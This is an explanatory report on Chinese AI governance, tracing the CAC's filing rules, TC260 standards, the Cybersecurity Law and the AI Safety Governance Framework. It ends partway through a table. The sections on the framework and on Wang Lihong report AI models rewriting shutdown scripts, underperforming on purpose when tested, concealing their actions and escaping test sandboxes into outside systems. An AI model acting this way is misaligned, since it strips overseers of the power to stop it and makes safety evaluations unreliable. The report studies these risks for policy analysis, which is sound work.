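# Which Chinese agencies hold responsibility for frontier AI safety

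## What would count as responsibility for frontier AI safety in China?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such systems. The harm could come from cyberattacks, from help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or from loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or reverse what it does. Many bodies in China have some part in preventing these harms, including an internet regulator, a standards committee, several ministries, the security services, state-backed laboratories and an association of research institutes. All of them work under the Communist Party.

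Most Chinese AI regulation addresses issues other than frontier safety. Control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for the binding rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Frontier risks received fuller official treatment in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. In it, the cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and the national computer emergency centre (CNCERT/CC) warned that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems, and called for humans to keep final control over what those systems do.

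One recent official draft puts numbers on the word "frontier". In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) proposed to require a licence for exporting the core technology of certain large models. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a model falls under the proposal if it passes any one of three marks:

- training that used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing;
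- at least two trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training;
- a place in the global top ten in public evaluations.

ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the parameter threshold and, as of 20 October, none above the computing threshold, since the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. The top-ten criterion is the loosest, because a model could qualify through a ranking by usage or training efficiency as well as by ability. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the draft also proposes an outright export ban on AI that is good at writing malicious code, escaping from sealed test environments and copying itself. A safety tester would look for these same abilities, but an export catalogue governs only what leaves the country, so a company could still build and run such a system in China.

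### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and official texts seldom specify which. In 2024 TC260 published technical requirements for generative AI services and gave them the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It explained that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, while "security" would suggest deliberate abuse or sabotage.

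The requirements cover more than the English words "safety" or "security" suggest. They name more than 30 risks, from algorithmic bias and copyright infringement to wrong answers about China's political system. TC260 later turned them into a national standard. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month, and it lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. An agency's mandate over *anquan* may therefore include speech.

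The ambiguity matters most in the Party's own instructions. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of top Party leaders that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. The clause names no agency. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." A translator could defensibly write "AI security" in either version. Sheehan infers that the clause concerns large-scale danger to the public, because it appears in a passage on public security and disaster relief, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while generative AI content comes up in a separate section. The follow-up was less clear. An official explainer mentioned employment,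 privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

Officials still use *anquan* in both ways. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, warned of frontier models that had bypassed test environments and entered outside companies' live systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Twelve days later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI *anquan* that began with threats to China's political environment and went on to AI-driven cyberattacks, leaks of secrets and war, according to UDN's *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險*, a Taiwanese news report. The word alone is therefore poor evidence of a frontier mandate, and the risks listed with it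 are better evidence.

### How the party-state is layered

China's party-state combines Communist Party and government bodies in one system, with the Party ranked higher. At the top, the Party's central commissions each set direction in their own field and work through an office, often inside a government agency. The CAC houses the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and MOST has housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission since 2023. Commissions are powerful partly because of who sits on them. The cyberspace commission brings together the heads of all important Party and state bodies, as the China scholar Rogier Creemers explains in *In a League of Its Own*, an interview by Kuo (2023).

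The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans, including the 2017 AI development plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Below it, the ministries, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, write almost all of China's AI regulations, according to Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Higher bodies give political direction and approval but usually don't change the detailed requirements. The standards committees, research institutes and laboratories further down know the models best but have the least authority over others.

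A single body can have both a Party name and a state name. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a State Council notice of March 2018 described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates". Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and it uses its state name when it fines companies and meets foreign officials. The leaders and address are the same under both names, and when DigiChina looked, the banner on the CAC's website alternated between the Party's hammer and sickle and the State Council's emblem.

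The 2018 notice lists the CAC among the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee. China Media Project instead puts it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, but the notice is the better authority. The CAC's link to that department is through its director, who is also a deputy head there, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The CAC's double identity makes it harder to establish who is responsible for what. Chinese agencies typically publish a document that fixes their duties, structure and staff, but as of 2022 the CAC had not done so.

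### What each kind of document can compel

An agency may write at length about frontier risk without imposing any obligations. How far a document binds companies depends largely on its type, and the table ranks the main types by legal force.

| Document | Usual issuer | Force on AI companies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, with penalties | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 |
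| Departmental rule | A ministry or the CAC, often several together | Binding within the issuer's field | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Mandatory standard | National standards bodies | Binding technical requirements | Agent safety standard, still a draft in September 2026 |
| Recommended standard | National standards bodies | None alone; strong when a regulator tests against it | Basic safety requirements for generative AI |
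| Policy opinion | State Council, ministries or the CAC | None directly; guides officials | Draft opinions on data rules for AI, November 2026 |
| Framework | Standards committee or expert body | None; often a preview of standards | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |

Even a law that mentions AI may do little for frontier safety. The amended Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million*, the clause states principles in favour of both development and security regulation. The law also raises the maximum corporate fine to RMB 10 million, but the fines are for failures of network and information security.

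Departmental rules bind companies when State Council agencies issue them. DigiChina questions whether the CAC's rules belong in this category, because the CAC is outside the State Council. Even so, the CAC ordered Chinese app stores to remove the ride-hailing company DiDi's apps in 2021 and fined the company US$1.2 billion a year later.

Opinions and notices from government agencies are not legally enforceable, though the press often treats them as if they were. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a policy on AI agents, which City News Service reported under the headline *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Under the policy, high-risk sectors would face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. Most of the binding force has to come from later instruments, and Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking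 Loose’* reports that drafting of a mandatory standard on agent safety has begun. An opinion can also restate existing duties. According to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), the National Data Administration's November 2026 draft would have AI companies avoid generating content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. That duty is binding because of those laws and regulations.

Recommended standards can bind providers more than their name suggests. TC260 wrote its generative AI requirements partly as a reference for the authority that judges services. Before offering a model to the public, a provider must complete a filing by submitting the model and a safety assessment to the CAC system, and China Media Project reports that the model must meet the CAC's standards to pass. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the final version of the requirements, the translators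 doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so fast.

A framework has no legal force, but it can start the process that leads to a standard. TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed four months after the first framework came out in 2024. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer point out that some standards from the draft plan, including those on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. This does not guarantee similar progress on weapons or loss of control.

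Sometimes a single announcement contains measures of different grades. The export catalogue proposed in October 2026 had no legal force, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. But the same announcement required exporters, with immediate effect, to register exports of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) found that the scope of that duty remained unsettled.

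### Seven functions and the test for a lead authority

Responsibility for frontier AI safety consists of seven functions, and a body may perform one well but have no role in the others.

- Writing rules: issuing binding text that places duties on the developers of advanced models.
- Setting standards: turning a general duty into measurable requirements.
- Testing models: having the staff, equipment and access to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities.
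- Enforcement: fining a developer, suspending a service or keeping a model off the market.
- Incident response: receiving reports when something goes wrong, warning others and organising containment.
- Coordination between agencies: getting other parts of the party-state to act, and settling disputes among them.
- Representation abroad: speaking for China in talks on frontier risk and signing statements.

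A lead authority is a body with a published mandate over frontier risk, the technical means to judge it, and the power to bind developers and other agencies. Testing provides the technical means, while binding developers requires writing and enforcing rules, and binding other agencies requires coordination. The remaining functions strengthen a claim to lead but cannot establish it. A standards committee depends on a regulator to impose its requirements, and an emergency centre may learn of a danger only after a model is in use. Diplomacy is even weaker evidence. A vice minister of MOST attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks. Sheehan observed in 2024 that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories.

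Requiring a *published* mandate is open to challenge, because so much of Chinese politics runs on informal authority. According to Sheehan's 2026 guide, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared, but never made the role public. Such a role may carry real authority inside the system, but developers cannot look up whom they must answer to, and the leadership can reassign the role without notice. The lead on AI policy has moved more than once. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, identify MOST as the key agency from 2017, the CAC from 2020, and the CAC together with the NDRC from late 2022.

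The test is strict, and a body that fails it may still matter a great deal. Several agencies could split the seven functions and protect the public adequately, provided that one of them, or a commission above them, could make the others act in time. The Asia Society briefing, which uses a similar list of five functions, finds no agency that combines them all in the United States either.

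## What powers does the Cyberspace Administration have over advanced models?

The CAC can inspect an AI model before launch, keep it off the public market in China and penalise its provider after launch. These powers come from five sets of binding rules that it issued with other agencies between December 2021 and April 2026.

| Rules | In force from | Agencies that signed with the CAC | Main duties |
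|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | File the algorithm; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic content ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security | Label realistic fakes; verify users' identities |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | NDRC, Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, National Radio and Television Administration | Assess the service's safety and file it |
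| Labelling | September 2025 | MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, National Radio and Television Administration | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's hidden data |
| Human-like interaction services | July 2026 | NDRC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | Assess the service's security and file its algorithm |

The CAC's early rules covered what people see online, because the agency mainly wanted to control political content. It made platforms file their recommendation algorithms, which choose the news and videos in a feed, if those algorithms could sway public opinion. It then extended the filing system to deepfakes and chatbots.

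The newest rules cover chatbots that imitate human companions. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the rules a significant addition to China's AI framework, and Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026) describes a multi-layered regime centred on the CAC. The rules also propose a shared platform for "sandboxes", closed environments for running AI systems safely. According to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*, this is the first time the idea has appeared in Chinese AI governance.

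MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, signed all five sets of rules. The NDRC first signed with the generative AI measures. Sheehan notes that it has been the second-listed signatory on key regulations since mid-2023, although it did not sign the labelling rules. The co-signers have their own enforcement powers. Under the generative AI measures, each agency supervises providers within its own field, so a company may have to answer to the police or the broadcasting regulator as well as to the CAC.

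All five sets of rules define their scope by the type of service. The provider of a public chatbot therefore has the same duties whether its model is weak or very capable.

### How a model gets through filing

For advanced models, the filing duty in the generative AI measures matters most. A national standard, which CSET translated, sets out the tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, describes the procedure around them:

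1. The provider works out whether it has to file. The duty covers services for the public in China that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes publicly available chatbots and image generators.
2. The provider assesses its training data, its model and its safety measures, with or without an outside evaluator. The assessment includes running the model against banks of test questions.
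3. The provider gives the cyberspace regulators access to the model before launch, so that they can check its performance for themselves.
4. The provincial cyberspace authority and the national CAC both decide. The model can register only if both approve it.
5. After launch, the provider monitors what users type in and maintains emergency measures. After an important update, it repeats the safety assessment in-house.

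Concordia AI says the process resembles licensing. Authorities approved the first batch in August 2023, including services from Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu AI. A year later, a CAC vice minister said more than 180 models had been approved, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024). Concordia AI counted 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year. These figures cover only approvals, so they do not show how often the CAC rejects a model or why.

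A provider refused by either level cannot lawfully offer the service to the public. The generative AI measures include no appeal procedure or timetable for reapplying. If a provider breaks the measures, for instance by launching without filing, the authorities penalise it under the cybersecurity, data security, personal information and science laws. If those laws set no penalty for the violation, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The older rules on recommendation algorithms allow fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 (at most about US$15,000), so suspension is a much greater threat to a large developer.

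The CAC has also delayed launches without refusing anyone. In 2023, companies held back chatbots for months while the agency finished the generative AI measures, then released several major products when the measures took effect in August, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026).

The measures also require a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and to supply the necessary technical support. The inspecting agencies could use these requirements to begin investigating a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

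### What the tests measure

The filing standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The table gives its main numerical tests.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
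| Model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The standard's allocation of questions prioritizes political, social and discriminatory content. Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography and false information. Another nine concern discrimination. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14, which cover commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers. These minimums total 1,130 questions, 850 of them on the first 17 risks. A provider can distribute the rest of the 2,000 as it likes.

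The other tools have the same emphasis. A provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and social risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Neither the library nor the set of questions that a model should refuse has to cover any risk beyond these 17.

The standard also tests questions that the model *should* answer, because a cautious developer could otherwise pass the refusal test with a chatbot that declines every political question. These harmless questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other topics, and the model may refuse at most one in twenty.

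None of the 31 risks is about a model escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The standard lists terrorism only as content that promotes it. The catch-all item for other illegal content might cover instructions for making a pathogen, but a provider could meet the requirement for that item without asking any questions about biology. The standard's predecessor, a technical document from February 2024, mentioned deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks as "long-term risks", as Concordia AI points out, but the new list omits them.

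The method is also poorly suited to assessing frontier risks. A model passes the content test if 90% of its answers are acceptable, so it can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That may be reasonable for offensive remarks, which each do limited harm, but one complete and correct set of weapons instructions could be enough to cause a disaster. A bank of questions also doesn't measure what an agent does over many steps with access to tools, which is where the danger from agents lies.

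Some of the standard's security requirements go beyond content. Developers must audit their code, check models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watch for malicious inputs and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. These measures mostly protect the model and its data from theft or sabotage by outsiders, and a regulator could not use them to assess how dangerous a capable model is.

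Many of the companies that must pass the tests helped to write them. The drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as CNCERT/CC, universities and state-backed laboratories. This gives the CAC access to technical knowledge it may lack, but it also gives developers a say in how demanding the requirements are.

### The law behind the rules

The Cybersecurity Law is the main statute behind the CAC's role. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the CAC's Party office and a commission of the national legislature as the law's two principal drafters. Article 9 puts the national cyberspace authorities in charge of coordinating cybersecurity work, while the telecommunications and police authorities supervise their own fields.

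The first amendment to the Cybersecurity Law since it took effect in 2017 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). It added an article on AI, Article 20. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) explains that some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for one. In CSET's translation of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision".

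The subject of every clause in Article 20 is "the state". The article places no duty on developers, and none of the law's penalty articles refers to it. It gives the CAC a statutory basis for saying that AI risk is part of cybersecurity, but the CAC has to rely on other articles or its own rules to compel a company to do anything.

Those other articles do bind AI companies as operators of networks and providers of network products. A company must:

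- protect its network from intrusion and keep logs for at least six months;
- have an emergency plan, act on it when an incident occurs and report the incident;
- fix security defects in its products immediately, and tell users and the authorities about them;
- make changes when officials summon its head over a serious security risk.

An ordinary failure to protect a network can bring a fine of RMB 10,000 to 50,000. The maximum fine, RMB 10 million (about US$1.5 million), is small for a frontier developer and is reserved for exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

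The penalties are harsher for failures of content control than for failures of network protection. A company that fails to stop the spread of prohibited information, including what its own chatbot publishes, faces the same maximum fine if the consequences are exceptionally severe. The authorities can then also suspend its business, close its website or revoke its licence. The corresponding article on network protection provides only for warnings, correction orders and fines, even if a security failure disables a power grid.

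The law is also poorly suited to cases where an AI agent breaks into someone else's systems. Article 29 forbids individuals and organisations to intrude into networks or to supply tools made for intrusion. If the conduct is not a crime, the police can fine an organisation up to RMB 1 million. It is unclear whether a developer violates the article when its agent breaks in without instructions. The police would also impose the penalty, so the CAC would not have the main enforcement role in the scenario that its officials now describe.

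### The agent opinions of May 2026

The opinions on AI agents, which the CAC issued with the NDRC and MIIT, come closer to frontier risk. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) lists "loss of operational control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities. Reuters translates the phrase as "operational loss of control". In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named a similar risk, "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控), among the reasons for issuing the opinions.

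Both phrases cover more than loss of control as a frontier risk. An agent that deletes a user's files or spends money without permission is out of control in the everyday sense, even if its owner can still switch it off. The opinions mostly address this kind of problem. They call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone. Under the opinions, the user should always know what the agent has decided and have the final say.

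The Reuters report overstates the force of the opinions by presenting them as obliging developers to get better at noticing when an agent misbehaves, stopping it and repairing the damage. In the bilingual text on Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the passage is in an item on improving the tools for building agents, in a chapter on the foundations for development. It doesn't name developers as responsible, and it sets no deadline or penalty.

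The opinions apply the filing and recall measures to sensitive sectors and key industries, where the cyberspace authorities and each sector's regulator are also to decide how companies may use agents. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Any penalty would have to come from other laws, rules or standards.

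This division is based on where a company uses an agent, although frontier risk depends largely on what the underlying model can do. A highly capable agent sold for office work could fall into the lightly supervised category, even though an attacker might use it to search for weaknesses in a hospital's network. The opinions warn against automated attacks, but this does not move the agent into the stricter category.

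Geopolitechs says catastrophic risk is not the document's main focus. It adds that many Chinese experts think those who warn about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. That argument is plausible for an agent on a company's own servers, but weaker if the agent can break out of the environment where those limits apply. By September, a CAC official was publicly warning of such breakouts.

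### Wang Lihong's warning

At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, described five AI security challenges. Global Times lists them as inherent technical weaknesses, model control, AI agents, misuse and "technological hegemony". Under model control, she said that frontier models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. She also included recent incidents of models escaping from test environments and, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, called for particular vigilance over them.

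Her statement is good evidence that the CAC now treats the escape of a model as a security problem. It does little to show that the CAC regulates this risk, because it created no duty and announced no test or penalty. The rest of her list was broad, ranging from biased data and job losses to foreign export controls. On biology and genetics, she said that AI makes breaches of research ethics more likely, but she did not mention weapons.

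The incidents also show a gap in the CAC's powers. They happened during safety testing, but a company has to file only when it wants to offer a service to the public. A developer could train a model, run it internally and lose control of it without ever having to file.

### Is the CAC already the frontier regulator?

No other Chinese agency has power over general-purpose models comparable to the CAC's. It can examine a model before public release and withhold approval, and companies have organised their launches around its decisions. Sheehan names it as the best Chinese counterpart for talks on mandatory testing of frontier models. He also says that over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents. Two of those bodies, TC260 and CNCERT/CC, wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework.

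The CAC might not need a new law to test for some of these risks. Providers already bring their models to it, and the risk list and question banks are in a recommended standard that TC260 can propose to revise. If a new version added tests for weapons knowledge or hacking ability, any company that wanted to launch a public chatbot would have a strong reason to run them.

The objection is that the present system doesn't test for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, researchers told Reuters. No test in the filing standard would have measured that ability. Finding it takes specialists who can give a model tools, set up realistic systems for it to attack and watch what it does, perhaps for hours. Adding questions to the test bank would not be enough. China has not proposed placing independent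 monitors inside AI companies, so the CAC would depend on what a developer chose to show it before launch.

The CAC's expertise is harder to judge from outside. Sheehan calls it a Party-centric organisation that focuses on content and ideology, and its record up to 2024 supports him. But Wang works in its cybersecurity bureau, and CNCERT/CC and TC260 give it technical support that an agency that only censored content would not have. Those two bodies might be able to design better tests, but they would still need time with the models and expertise in fields such as biology, which are far from the CAC's usual work.

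On this evidence, the CAC controls which AI services can be offered to the public but does not yet regulate frontier risk. Refusing or suspending a model because of a dangerous capability would be strong evidence of a change, as would adding a test for such a capability to the filing process. The CAC had announced neither by mid-September 2026, when Reuters reviewed China's preparations for loss of control over AI.

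## What do China's national standards say about loss of control and weapons misuse?

The TC260 standard behind the CAC's filing tests does not cover weapons or loss of control. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework probably contains China's fullest official description of those two dangers. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024.

### Who writes the framework

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the state body in charge of national standards. Its working group on AI is WG9. In practice, the CAC directs TC260's AI work. Sheehan and Singer describe TC260 as an organisation under the CAC, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) credits the CAC in its preface with guiding the drafting.

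The committee brings in outside organisations to write its texts, and the main contributors have changed over time:

- Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024 in TC260's name. The CAC guided the work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report.
- Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, with CNCERT/CC as joint issuer. The contributors included research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.
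- Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), counts 26 organisations in all.

The CAC guided the work on version 3.0 and supplied some of its drafters, so the text is good evidence of the agency's thinking, even though only the standards committee's name is on the cover.

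The table compares the three versions on every point except weapons, which need a longer explanation.

| Topic | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility, listed as an ethical risk | A new principle on preventing it | Escape from human control still a possibility; related behaviour that models have already shown, listed as a model risk |
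| Self-improvement | No mention | A sudden "leap" in intelligence | A trend that has already appeared |
| Open-weight models | Open source as a help to supply security | A source of spreading defects and "malicious models" | Users can strip out safeguards; nobody can repair every copy |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and a long appendix |
| Risk grading | By features, functions and uses | By intelligence, type of use and scale | By the same three factors |

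### Loss of control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treats loss of control as a possible future risk. It is the last item in the list of risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The item describes AI that gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". In a summary table that pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, the only countermeasure for loss of control is a requirement that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields should have emergency controls.

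Version 2.0 gave loss of control more weight. According to The Straits Times, the new version added that an AI system's intelligence might leap suddenly and unexpectedly far before the system began to seek resources and power. It also added a governance principle on "preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, China Daily reported. In his reading, the core aim was now to keep the technology under human control. The main countermeasure was for developers to build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

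By 2026 TC260 treated part of the problem as already real. Version 3.0 still presents an AI that escapes human control as a possibility, in the last of its three groups of risks. But it lists related behaviour in the first group, among the risks that come from the model itself, under the heading "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). An accompanying box describes three things that models have done, according to industry reports:

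- After users told them to shut down, some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and went on working.
- Some models that recognised a test performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better assessment.
- Some models broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

The last case resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models. TC260 relies here on others' reports and does not claim to have seen the behaviour in its own tests.

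The first two cases weaken safeguards that Chinese regulators already count on. A one-click shutdown is of limited use against a model that can disable it. Filing tests rely on a model's answers to show what it can do, so a model that conceals its abilities could pass them. TC260 says that such behaviour raises new challenges for interrupting AI systems and for the validity of safety evaluations.

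The preface to version 3.0 goes further, saying that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which models help to improve themselves, speeding up progress. The drafters ask whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and they call for vigilance. The preface sets no limit on using AI to develop AI.

In 2024 TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0, from 2026, adds risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) and proposes research on shared rules for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). But its principle on loss of control gives agents' misbehaviour as the leading example, and that phrase also covers everyday faults, as it does in the CAC's agent opinions.

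### Weapons knowledge

TC260 has recognised weapons misuse as a risk since the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce what "non-experts" need in order to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It proposed three technical measures: developers should keep sensitive data on these weapons out of the training set, AI systems should not have features that are open to abuse, and the industry should get better at tracing who uses a system and for what.

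Version 2.0 was more precise. It warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons, and of extremists who might get that knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

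That acknowledgement weakens the framework's most concrete measure. Excluding weapons data from training may reduce a model's knowledge of weapons, but the model can still learn a good deal of relevant chemistry and biology from ordinary scientific material. Retrieval bypasses the exclusion because it can supply a dangerous document that was never in the training data. A user could also train the missing knowledge back into an open-weight model. Developers would therefore need to test what the finished model can do, but version 1.0 described no such test for weapons. It also did not define "sensitive data".

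OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that dominate the American debate, but only in general terms, so the report is weak evidence of what TC260 now asks developers to do about weapons. China's arms control white paper of late 2025 was narrower. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, it discussed combining AI with chemicals that have civilian and military uses, but no other way AI might help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

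Coverage of cyberattacks has grown the most. In 2024 TC260 mentioned AI-designed cyber weapons in the same item as nuclear and biological ones. In version 3.0 cybersecurity has its own section with three risks. The first is that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in plain language. The second is that defences built on fixed rules may fail against attacks that adapt. In the third, an agent with a legitimate task goes beyond the rules, forms an intention to attack and breaks into a system, with no human attacker involved. TC260 says this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. The Cybersecurity Law leaves this case unclear, where an agent intrudes without instructions from its developer.

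### Open-weight models and agents

TC260's view of open-weight models has changed more than its view of any other subject. In Version 1.0, it recommended open-source release as one way to protect China's access to AI technology. It warned that flaws in a base model could pass to products built on it, but didn't mention that criminals might retrain such a model. TC260 added a warning about criminal retraining in Version 2.0, but Sheehan and Singer found the proposed response unsatisfying because it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread.

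Version 3.0 compares closed and open models. Developers of closed models design the safety mechanisms, which outsiders find hard to audit. Users of open models may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and no one can update every copy. The agent opinions of May 2026 provide for product recalls in sensitive sectors, but a developer cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

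The main addition in version 3.0 is a category for agents, which has four risks: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that agents were added because AI went from answering questions to carrying out tasks from late 2025, and what agents do online now affects the physical world (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

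The appendix on agents takes up 14 pages of the English text, compared with four for risk grading. OhmyNews compares its controls to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk actions. When the agent is retired, the operator withdraws its credentials and shuts down any of its processes still running. These controls are sensible for agents that stay within their permissions, but less reliable against a model that obtains permissions nobody gave it, which TC260 describes elsewhere in the document.

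### How risk grading would work

Version 3.0 grades risk by three main factors: where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Precautions should match the grade. OhmyNews reports that there are five levels, with detailed rules to follow for each industry.

To illustrate how the factors work, suppose a company has built a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and the model appears in three settings.

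| Setting | Use | Intelligence | Scale |
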